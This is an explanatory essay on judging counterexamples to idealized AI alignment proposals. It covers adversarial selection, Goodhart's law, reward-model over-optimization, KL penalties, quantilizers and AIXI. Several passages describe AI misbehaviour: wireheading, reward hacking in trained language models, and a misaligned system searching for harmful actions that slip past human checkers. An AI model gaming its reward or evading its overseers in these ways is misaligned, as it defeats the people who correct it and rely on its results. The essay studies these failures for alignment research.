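# When a counterexample should rule out an idealized alignment proposal

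## What an idealized proposal is and what a counterexample to it shows

AI alignment is the study of how to get artificial intelligence systems to do what people intend. An alignment proposal is a method for doing this, stated in enough detail that people can criticize it. A very simple proposal is to let an AI system act, have a person rate the results, and adjust the system until its actions earn high ratings. The person is the overseer, the usual word for whoever judges a system's actions or answers. Another AI system can also be the overseer. The rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimizes in place of what people want.

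Researchers often state alignment proposals for a simpler world than the real one. They may assume that the overseer makes no mistakes, that computing power is free, or that the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. Each of these is an idealization, an assumption that its author knows is false but makes to simplify a proposal or an objection to it. Idealizations are common across the sciences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives frictionless planes, point masses and omniscient agents as familiar examples. A critic who wants to reject a calculation about a frictionless plane has to show that friction matters to the question, not merely that real planes have friction.

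A counterexample is a situation that meets a proposal's stated assumptions but still ends badly, or that shows one of the assumptions to be implausible. A critic of the rating scheme might describe a system that learns to tamper with the overseer's camera, so that the ratings rise while the results get worse. An informal counterexample told step by step from the proposal to the disaster is called a failure story. Researchers disagree about how to respond to a counterexample. Some would drop the proposal, some would repair it, and others would reply that the simplification causes the problem and that removing the simplification will fix it.

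### A false assumption or a faulty inference

The Millennium Bridge, a footbridge in London, opened on 10 June 2000. With up to 2,000 people on it, it swayed sideways more than its designers had expected. Many walkers had to hold on to the balustrades, and the bridge closed on 12 June. Until then, bridge engineers had paid little attention to sideways sway. They expected the sideways pushes from a crowd to add up to almost nothing, because a walker pushes sideways with roughly a tenth of the downward force and people in a crowd do not step in time with one another.

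In the Ingenia article *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, two engineers from Arup, the firm that designed the bridge, blame the assumption about stepping. In their account, a few steps coincide by chance and the deck moves slightly. People find it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, so their pushes line up and the movement grows.

In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) dispute the inference rather than the assumption. When two walkers' steps mirror each other, their sideways pushes cancel exactly. But if the deck shifts left while their feet are down, one leg leans further from the vertical and pushes harder, while the other straightens and pushes less. The net force is then in the direction the deck is already moving. So on average, each walker slightly reduces the bridge's damping,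 the resistance that makes a sway die out. If the bridge's own damping is c₀ and each walker contributes an average of σ, which is negative, the total damping with N walkers is c₀ + Nσ. This reaches zero when N = −c₀/σ, and above that number the sway grows whether or not anybody is in step. Observations favour this account. Belykh and colleagues found little evidence of synchronized footsteps in reports on about thirty bridges that swayed under crowds.

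The choice between the two diagnoses has practical consequences. If the trouble starts when people fall into step, then a rule against it, like the order to break step that soldiers receive before a bridge, would make the original assumption true again and rescue the original reasoning. If Belykh and colleagues are right, the rule would not prevent the sway from starting. (Arup's repair, which relied mainly on 37 viscous dampers, raises c₀ and so helps on either account.)

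*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on research method, distinguishes two ways to criticize an alignment proposal. A critic can show that an assumption is implausible by describing a plausible situation in which it is false. This criticism depends entirely on how likely the situation is, so a defender can answer with evidence that it hardly ever arises. A critic can also show that the conclusion does not follow, by describing a situation that satisfies every assumption and still ends badly. If the proposal's author claimed a guarantee, evidence that the situation is rare does not answer this second criticism. The author has to supply the missing step or add an assumption that excludes the case, and the critic can then ask how plausible the new assumption is.

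Readers who confuse a counterexample with a forecast tend to think critics have made predictions when they haven't. The essay's example is wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task. Critics of reinforcement learning (training by reward) point out that a record of rewards is equally consistent with a system that pursues the task and one that pursues the reward, so the record alone cannot rule out the second. That would be a real gap in an argument for safety even if no system had ever wireheaded. Critics raise wireheading so often that an outsider could conclude they expect every such system to do it, but their argument gives no estimate of how many will.

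### Every situation, or nearly every situation

How much one bad situation matters also depends on what the proposal's author promised. Let S be the set of situations that the stated assumptions do not exclude. The worst-case standard is the requirement that

for every situation s in S, the method leads to an acceptable outcome in s.

A single s with an unacceptable outcome refutes this claim, however rare s may be. The average-case standard needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution D over the situations. In its most common form it is the requirement that

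when s is drawn from D, the method leads to an acceptable outcome with probability at least 1 − δ,

where δ (delta) is the rate of failure that people are willing to accept. To refute this, a critic must show that the failures together have a probability greater than δ, or else that D is the wrong distribution, because the system will meet different situations in use. A variant sets a limit on the average harm over D. Under that version one rare situation can be enough, if the harm in it is large.

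A coin example from the discussion under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* illustrates the difference. A plan relies on at least one coin landing heads, and a critic replies that they might all land tails. With ten fair coins, the probability of this is 1 in 1,024, which rules out the plan if δ is one in a million but not if δ is one in a hundred. With billions of coins, it is so unlikely that nobody needs to plan for it. But a hundred separate failures, each with a probability of one in a thousand, could bring the total probability of failure close to 10 percent, and the essay warns that one counterexample is often a sign of many more like it.

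Some alignment research relies on average-case claims. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, wants to estimate how a neural network behaves by analysing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of running it on samples. One result in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concerns an estimator whose error is small on average over random settings of the weights. If the estimator does badly on a single network, that result still holds, but the failure may matter a great deal to anyone who plans to use that network, since training does not pick weights at random.

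The coin calculation assumes that the coins fall by chance. If someone who wants the plan to fail can place them by hand, the number of coins offers no protection. This is an example of adversarial selection, in which a search process favours exactly the inputs or actions on which a proposal fails. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* shows how easily researchers misjudge where it is present. Suppose that a misaligned AI system proposes actions and ten clever people check each one for hidden traps. Even if only a tiny fraction of the possible actions would both do great harm and get past the checkers, that rarity offers little protection, because the system is searching for those actions.

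Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce the error on training examples. It is not a search for dangerous networks. If some possible networks would pass through training and cause a catastrophe later, the risk depends on how common they are among the networks that training could find. If half of the networks it could find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half. The mere existence of a bad case therefore settles very little about the outcome of training, although it is close to decisive when the case is an action open to a hostile system.

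### Whom the idealization favours

Both sides in these disputes make simplifying assumptions. A proposal may assume unlimited computing power and a perfect overseer, which seem at first to make its task easier, since no real project will have either. A critic may assume that training has produced a maximally unlucky network, one that behaves perfectly on every training example and badly afterwards, or that the network reasons in an unrealistically tidy way. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) build their counterexamples around a network that predicts by inference in a single well-defined probability model. They grant that real networks will be messier, but argue that such a network is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so a method that has to work in the worst case has to work for it.

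A proposal that fails under favourable assumptions seems to be in deeper trouble than one that fails under worst-case assumptions. If a method goes wrong even when the overseer never errs, an overseer who makes mistakes is unlikely to save it. The online essay *unbounded analysis* uses the same reasoning to claim that if nobody can solve a problem with infinite computing power, nobody can solve it with less. Failure with the worst possible network shows only that the method isn't guaranteed to work. Its defenders can still reply that training almost never produces such a network, a claim people can investigate.

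I would be too quick, though, to treat this ranking as a rule.

Conclusions about an ideal case carry over to a real one only if a system's behaviour approaches the ideal behaviour as its properties approach the ideal, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Ronald Laymon. In some cases this fails, and the system at the limit behaves unlike systems some way short of it. The condition may fail for computing power, because more of it lets an overseer check more carefully but also lets a search over actions run longer and find a very rare action that fools the overseer. Assuming more computing power, which was meant to help the proposal, may then produce the counterexample, and a weaker system might never have found that action.

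Generous assumptions can also hide a failure by removing the difficulty the proposal was supposed to overcome. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) offers a way to check for this. In its example, Alice has pointed a rocket at the Moon, and Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can get much of the physics wrong and still be useful for judging Bob's argument, but it must let the Moon move. In AI, the equivalent of a fixed Moon would be a model in which the system chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm". Nobody can use that model to study whether people can specify what harm is, because the labels already specify which action is harmful.

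### The builder-breaker method

Christiano and colleagues organize their research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it might fail. The builder says how the trained system should behave in that case, and the breaker describes a bad system that the same training could produce instead. The builder may then ask for details and try to show that the scenario is inconsistent or implausible. If the builder succeeds, the breaker looks for another scenario; otherwise, the builder needs a new method. The breaker may omit details only if they could be supplied on request, as a mathematician skips routine steps in a proof. To win, the builder needs a method that is competitive as well as safe, meaning that it costs little more and performs little worse than the unsafe alternative. A breaker would have trouble even raising the matter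 of cost if the proposal assumed unlimited computing power. Christiano and colleagues use a worst-case standard, so one surviving case rules a method out. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* points out that a builder can instead argue for a probabilistic conclusion, and the breaker then has to find failures that are probable enough to matter.

### Four questions to ask of a counterexample

A breaker can win under the rules of the game without settling whether anyone should abandon the method. Four questions bear on that decision.

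1. Whom does the idealization favour? It may help the proposal or the objection, and unlimited computing power can help both.

2. Does anything search for the error? The search might come from the AI system itself, from the training procedure, or from an outside attacker.

3. Can people see the error and correct it before harm? Walkers on the Millennium Bridge could feel it sway, and it closed within two days. Below the critical number of walkers, however, there was no sign of the effect at all, and the engineers writing in Ingenia warned that a bridge's good record with smaller crowds is no guide to its behaviour with larger ones.

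4. Does the counterexample survive when the idealization is gone? Physicists can put friction back into a model of an ice rink and see what changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes idealizations that nobody can take out without dismantling the model altogether.

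## Linear approximations and imperfect measures of value

A linear model assumes that each extra unit of something adds the same amount of value, however much of it there already is. Engineers and economists routinely use linear models without disaster, even though almost nobody believes this assumption about anything they care about. The error does harm when someone relies on the model far from the conditions where they fitted it. A proposal can avoid this by requiring small changes and a new measurement after each one.

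### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true value of doing x units of something is f(x) = 10x − x². Near x = 0, f rises by about 10 per unit, so the linear model fitted there is 10x. If x can range from 0 to 100, the model is highest at x = 100, where it predicts a value of 1,000. The true value there is 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000.

With a range of 0 to 4, maximizing the same model gives x = 4. The true value is then 24, close to the best possible value of 25. With a range of 0 to 1,000, the true value is −990,000. The model's error is x² in all three cases, and only the range of options differs.

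Now suppose the search moves one unit at a time and fits a new line after each move. The slope at x is 10 − 2x, and the search stops when the slope reaches zero.

| Move | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 1 to 2 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| 2 to 3 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 3 to 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

The search ends at x = 5, the true maximum, even though every prediction along the way was too high by exactly 1. A critic who objects that value isn't linear is right about both searches, but the objection is a reason to reject only the one that jumps to 100.

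### How short a step has to be

The general result behind the table is the descent lemma, a textbook fact about optimization that takes its name from the case of minimizing a function. For a function that someone wants to maximize, suppose that the slope never changes by more than L per unit of distance. Then for any starting point x and any step d,

f(x + d) ≥ f(x) + f′(x)·d − (L/2)·d².

The term f′(x)·d is the gain that the linear model predicts, and (L/2)·d² is the most by which that prediction can be too high. Halving the step halves the predicted gain but cuts the possible error to a quarter, so a short enough step uphill always helps. If the search sets d = η·f′(x), where η (eta) is the step size, the inequality becomes

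f(x + d) ≥ f(x) + η·(1 − Lη/2)·f′(x)².

Each step therefore improves the result if the slope isn't zero and η is between 0 and 2/L. The same holds in many dimensions, with the gradient in place of the slope.

In the example L is 2, so η has to be below 1. With η = 1/2 the search goes straight from 0 to 5. With η = 1 it jumps from 0 to 10, where the slope is −10, then jumps back to 0 and repeats this forever. The true value is 0 at both points, so the search never improves. Fitting a new line after every jump therefore gives no protection if the steps are too long.

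People rarely know L. Trust-region methods do without it by setting a radius within which they rely on the model. They propose the best step inside that radius and compute

ρ = actual gain ÷ predicted gain.

A common rule rejects the step and shrinks the radius if ρ is below 1/4, and enlarges the radius if ρ is above 3/4. With a starting radius of 100, the first proposal in the example has ρ = −9,000/1,000 = −9. If each rejection halves the radius, the search also rejects steps of 50, 25 and 12.5. It accepts a step of 6.25, where ρ is 0.375 and the true value is 23.4.

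Computing ρ, however, requires the true value at the proposed point. In a numerical calculation, finding that value takes almost no effort. But if the only way to learn the value at x = 100 is to go there, the method rejects the step only after the loss of 9,000 has happened. Trust regions protect people only when they can test a step safely or undo it, and when they measure the result accurately.

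### Why a linear optimum sits at a corner

The linear model led to the very end of the range because it was linear. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. From any point inside the allowed region, moving in the direction of the weights raises the sum at a constant rate, so only a constraint can stop the increase. The search then follows that constraint until it meets another, and it ends where no permitted direction raises the sum further. If the region is bounded, there is always an optimum at a corner.

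A farmer has 100 hectares and earns 300 per hectare from wheat and 200 from beans. The best linear plan is to plant only wheat, which earns 30,000. But suppose the farmer forgot that there is only enough water for 60 hectares of wheat, while beans need almost none. The plan then has 40 more hectares of wheat than the water can support. A neighbour with the same water supply who plants half of each out of habit would never have noticed the omission. With the water limit included, the best plan is 60 hectares of wheat and 40 of beans, which earns 26,000. This plan is another corner, and it uses all the water just as the old plan used all the land. If the farmer has forgotten a third limit, the new plan may break that one.

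A list of constraints that is right about typical plans can thus be good enough for someone who picks plans by habit. It is not good enough for an optimizer unless it is also right at the extreme point that the optimization selects.

### A fixed proxy with random error

Refitting requires someone who can keep measuring the true slope. In many alignment proposals nobody can, because people use a proxy when they cannot measure what they want. The proxy then stays fixed while the system optimizes it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

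In a simple model, the proxy is U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. Optimizing means keeping only outcomes with U at or above a threshold t, and optimizing harder means raising t. What happens to the average V of the remaining outcomes as t rises?

The outcome of selecting on a proxy depends on how its error, X, varies, and above all on how often X is extreme. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if X is constant, the proxy has the wrong numbers but ranks every output correctly, so selecting on it does no damage.

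Let true value V and error X be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let U = V + X. Outcomes with U of at least 10 have an average true value of about 5.1. With a threshold of 100, the average is about 50. About half of U in these outcomes comes from error, but the average true value still grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Now suppose X exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. The average true value is about 0.31 at a threshold of 10 and about 0.03 at a threshold of 100. The higher threshold gives a worse result, and in the limit the average falls to 0, the same as with no selection.

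The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high total. With two normal distributions, V = 5 and X = 5 has a probability density proportional to e⁻²⁵, while V = 0 and X = 10 has one proportional to e⁻⁵⁰, so a high total is far more likely to be split between value and error than to come from error alone. When the error follows the other distribution, it exceeds 10 once in a thousand cases, whereas the true value exceeds 5 about three times in ten million. Nearly every outcome with a high total then has an ordinary true value and an unusually large error.

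In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error X belongs to a slightly narrower class of heavy-tailed distributions and V's tail is sufficiently lighter than X's, the average of V returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without bound. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first case, since the optimization achieves nothing but leaves people no worse off than no optimization would.

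### Is the error really independent?

Both theorems assume that the error is unrelated to the true value, which is hard to believe. An expert may judge ordinary research plans well but still be fooled by one designed to manipulate the reader. Unlike random noise, the expert's error is then small for ordinary plans and enormous for some unusual ones, and a hard search will explore those.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, places this difficulty among four forms of Goodhart's law. In the first and mildest, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors, as in the model of value plus independent error. In the second, acting on the proxy breaks its causal link to the goal. In the third, extreme scores come from situations unlike those in which people checked the proxy. In the fourth, another agent manipulates the proxy. The essay argues that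 these forms tend to appear in roughly that order as optimization gets stronger. If so, tests under weak optimization would tend to reveal the mildest form first.

Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors probably aren't independent, and they show how little it takes to lose the good result. Let V again be normal with standard deviation 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, let the error be normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise let it be exactly 0. This proxy is right on average at every level of value, its errors have light tails, and it is perfectly accurate about the best outcomes. Yet a very high total almost always comes from a mediocre outcome with a large error, because a large error is much more common than a large V. The average of V levels off instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because among the mediocre outcomes a high total favours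 those with V close to 1, but the conclusion is the same.)

The benign theorem is true, but it gives little reason to trust any real proxy. To rely on it, a developer would have to argue that the error is unrelated to value in the region where the search ends up, and the developer has usually never examined that region.

### Penalties for moving away from a base model

Developers of language models often do optimize a fixed proxy, at least for a while. They train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and adjust the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model has errors, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model they started with. The quantity they maximize is

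E[U(π)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the new policy, the probability that the language model gives each answer, π₀ is the base model's policy, and β is the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over answers drawn from the new policy. It is zero if the policies are identical, and large if the new policy often gives answers that the base model would almost never give. The penalty is meant to work like a trust region, keeping the language model to answers that the reward model can score accurately.

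When rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain a lot of average reward while its KL divergence from the base model stays small. Suppose the reward of the base model's answers exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A new policy behaves like the base model 99 percent of the time and gives answers with a reward above 1,000 the other 1 percent. Its average reward is higher by about 15, and the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. If the rare answers instead have a reward above one million and appear once in 100,000 times, the average reward again rises by about 15, but the divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

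Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed reward distribution, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small positive divergence from the base model. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy can get an enormous reward and a tiny penalty while having hardly more true value than the base model. If value and error are instead independent and both light-tailed, weakening the penalty lets true value grow without limit.

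The heavy-tailed result shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still produce real value. They worry more about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed target. In those setups, once the reward is very high, a policy can raise it further by giving up some quality to make its rare exploits more extreme.

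They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They then searched directly for token sequences with very high reward. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of about 13 nats. This is evidence of light tails in those two models, although no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

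Limiting the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. If a stock-trading system's reward stops falling once losses reach a set size, the system has no reason to avoid larger losses. Given the counterexample, a developer who claims that the KL penalty makes reward errors safe must add an assumption about those errors, and light tails alone are not enough.

### Over-optimization measured in language models

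In experiments, the proxy and the true score usually rise together before they diverge. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. As training moved a language model away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. Kwa and colleagues find the decline puzzling if reward models have light tails, because light-tailed error that is independent of the value should not cause it. They think the error probably depends on the value, though they can't rule out heavier tails in the reward models Gao and colleagues used.

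More recent measurements show the same pattern with other kinds of proxy. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy is a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. When a model trained on medical questions was tested on a different medical benchmark, its gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while its rubric score kept climbing to 72 percent. In the science version, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

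Sometimes there is no early phase in which optimizing the proxy helps. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions, whose accuracy on 84 held-out items fell from 50 percent at step 15 to 33 percent at step 45 while the proxy reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 correct answers into incorrect ones and only 4 incorrect answers into correct ones. The model's answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was below 0.01, which would place this harm very close to the base model if the figure covers whole answers. But training software often logs an average per token, in which case the divergence for a whole answer would be hundreds of times larger.

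A cap on divergence might still work if developers knew where to set it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the cap to the amount of preference data behind the proxy. With M comparisons between answers and a divergence budget of K, they find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that model, a policy with budget K can gain at most σ·√(2K), however good the data. A policy trained on M comparisons can gain at most σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), however large the budget, where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 5.2σ, and ten times as many would raise the limit only to about 5.6σ.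 The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimization.

This theory's independence assumption is a large simplification, because it means that comparing some answers gives no information about any others. The formula still explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion.

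The closest parallel to refitting the line is to collect new preferences on the trained model's own answers, retrain the reward model, and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this with small language models. Over-optimization shrank with each round but didn't disappear, and for most methods the gains tapered off after three rounds. Keeping the preference data from all earlier rounds helped a great deal.

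Restarting each round from the base model was robust but limited how far the model could improve. Models that started from other points often failed to recover from over-optimization in an early round. In the parabola example, a search that goes too far can always return, because the slope at the new point is exact and leads towards the maximum. A trained model isn't guaranteed to recover, because even a new reward model is only an estimate.

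### Limiting the search with a quantilizer

Another way to handle an imperfect proxy is to optimize it less. Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, the agent draws from the top 1 percent. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

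The method comes with a guarantee that needs no description of what could go wrong. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside a slice with total probability q and scales up what remains by 1/q. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let h(a) be the harm from action a that the proxy leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

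expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

In the worst case, every harmful action lies in the top slice, and even then the harm grows only by a factor of 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the examples of 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01, and adds that no other strategy does better by this standard. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* praises quantilizers because they assume very little about what a catastrophe is, and because the theory defines "too much optimization" precisely enough to avoid it.

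Suppose the base distribution leads to a catastrophe once in a million decisions. With q = 0.01, the probability of catastrophe is at most 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per decision, which may be acceptable for a single decision. Over 10,000 decisions, the bounds add up to 10,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 1, so they no longer limit the probability of a catastrophe. If each decision actually carried an independent risk of 10⁻⁴, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 percent, compared with about 1 percent under simple imitation.

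A larger q lowers the guaranteed bound on the total risk but makes the agent less useful. To keep that bound below 10 percent over those 10,000 decisions, q has to be at least 0.1. To keep it to 1 percent, q has to be 1, so the agent does not optimize at all. The agent could instead quantilize once, over complete plans of 10,000 decisions. Picking one plan from the best tenth keeps the risk below 10 percent, but it is a much weaker selection than picking from the best tenth 10,000 times.

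People would also need about three million decisions without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident, from experience alone, that the rate is no higher than one in a million. And a long run of unusual choices can put the agent in situations that the people in the base distribution never faced, where their record no longer applies.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines the assumption that the proxy omits only harms. His theorem also covers omitted benefits, as long as they have an upper limit. If they have no limit, human behaviour could look harmless on average because great hidden benefits cancel great hidden harms. A quantilizer might then keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones, so its guarantee would no longer hold.

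Carey also compared quantilizers with imitation and full optimization in three simple games. The quantilizers scored better than the optimizers in all three. They clearly beat imitation only in a walking task with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game of the three where a theoretical guarantee applied.

Developers may also decide that limiting how strongly a system optimizes isn't worthwhile. The safety plan *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect it to be, because the limit weakens all of the system's planning, not just the harmful part. The 10,000-decision counterexample narrows the claim for quantilizers but doesn't rule them out. Their guarantee suits a small number of decisions for which people already have a base distribution they trust.

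### When the proxy leaves something out

Pessimistic results depend on idealizations as much as hopeful ones do. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with L attributes that people care about and a proxy that includes only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is better but uses up more of a shared budget, and each attribute has a lowest possible level.

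If the system maximizes such a proxy and settles in some state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. Suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, which the system could use to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the original state was not the maximum. This is the same kind of corner solution as in the farmer example, except that the omission is a value rather than a constraint.

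Their main theorem is that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any level you name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The theorem assumes compactness, which means roughly that, for any level of value you name, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example that shows why that proviso matters. People care equally about x and y, say happiness and beauty, and true value is x + y. Neither quantity can fall below 0, and together they must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximizes x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a total of 4.25. Optimizing this incomplete proxy therefore makes the world worse if it started at x = 3 and y = 3, where the total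 is 6, but better if it started at x = 2 and y = 2, where the total is 4.

The outcome depends on the floor under y. If y could fall to −10, the system would push it there to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would be about −5.7. The theorem is correct about a world with that low floor, but it does not show that the actual world has one.

Neth also finds the compactness condition too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit, even though a proxy can do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He instead requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The starting point x = 3 and y = 3 meets the condition, but x = 2 and y = 2 does not.

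Neth's version is easier to check against a real case, because it depends on whether losing this one thing completely would be worse than what we have today, whatever we gained in exchange. It is still a result about the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

The budget is also an idealization. Under it, raising one attribute never makes another easier to raise, so the model doesn't fit an economy in which, for example, healthier workers produce more.

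Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that their bad result no longer holds if people can update the proxy. People work out how much true value each attribute currently adds per unit of budget, put the J attributes that add the most into the proxy, let the system optimize for a short time, and then choose again. Each round improves true value if the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly between updates. The proof has the same form as the descent lemma, with a gain proportional to the distance moved and an error proportional to its square.

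Without the assumption about waste, the worst case is a system that destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe response to such a system is to switch it off at once.

Neth objects that a close variant of this scheme requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to true value. People who could do that would hardly need a proxy. In his less demanding fallback, people optimize the best proxy they have, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop when they get worse. This doesn't guarantee improvement, since the first step may already do harm. It also depends on people noticing a decline whose effects may appear late, and on a system that lets people stop it.

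The counterexample at x = 100 therefore rules out fitting a linear model once and maximizing it over everything, but not taking short steps with honest measurements. A proposal with a fixed proxy needs a repair because it doesn't include those measurements.

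## AIXI and agents with unlimited computing power

A proxy that works under a weak search may fail under a stronger one, and a program with unlimited computing power could carry out the strongest possible search. Nobody can run such a program, but the history of computer chess gives a reason to analyse one anyway.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside it. He was right about the Turk, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows from the one before, whereas a chess position does not determine the next move. Poe lacked the idea of searching through possible moves, and better machinery would not have supplied it.

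Claude Shannon described that search in 1950. The program lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Then it works backwards, marking each position with the best result it can reach when it is the program's turn, and the worst when it is the opponent's. A game counts as drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the search is finite and the program would play perfectly. Shannon estimated that it would have to examine about 10¹²⁰ lines. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, after programmers had found ways to search far less. One such method, alpha-beta pruning, drops a move as soon as a single reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined.

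Unbounded analysis is the study of what a program would do with as much computing power as it needed. Shannon's chess program was useful decades before any computer played well, because programmers knew what they were trying to approximate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks alignment is still where chess was in Poe's day, before anyone had described such a program. Nobody can write down a program that would be safe and useful even on a computer larger than the universe, so he thinks people are still confused about what such a program should compute.

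### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends the idea of exhaustive search to a world whose rules the agent does not know. At each time step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward r, which is a number. AIXI considers every program that could be turning its actions into percepts, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward:

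aₜ = arg maxₐₜ Σₑₜ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · W(a₁…aₘ, e₁…eₘ)

W(a₁…aₘ, e₁…eₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ.

Here t is the present step and m is the last step at which AIXI acts. Each Σₑ sums over the percepts that might arrive, and each maxₐ represents AIXI choosing the best action at that later step. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. It reads a program q and the actions, and prints percepts. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and each extra bit halves a program's weight. Programs whose output doesn't match the percepts so far drop out of the sum.

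Suppose AIXI has one step remaining and only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter program, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0. Under the longer one, going left earns 0 and going right earns 10. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for left and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for right, so AIXI goes right, even though it would earn nothing there under the program it considers more likely.

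*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though it doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. AIXI is also impossible to compute. It would have to know which programs keep printing percepts and which run forever without printing another, and no algorithm can decide this in general. Programmers have built rough approximations that can play simple games such as a version of Pac-Man.

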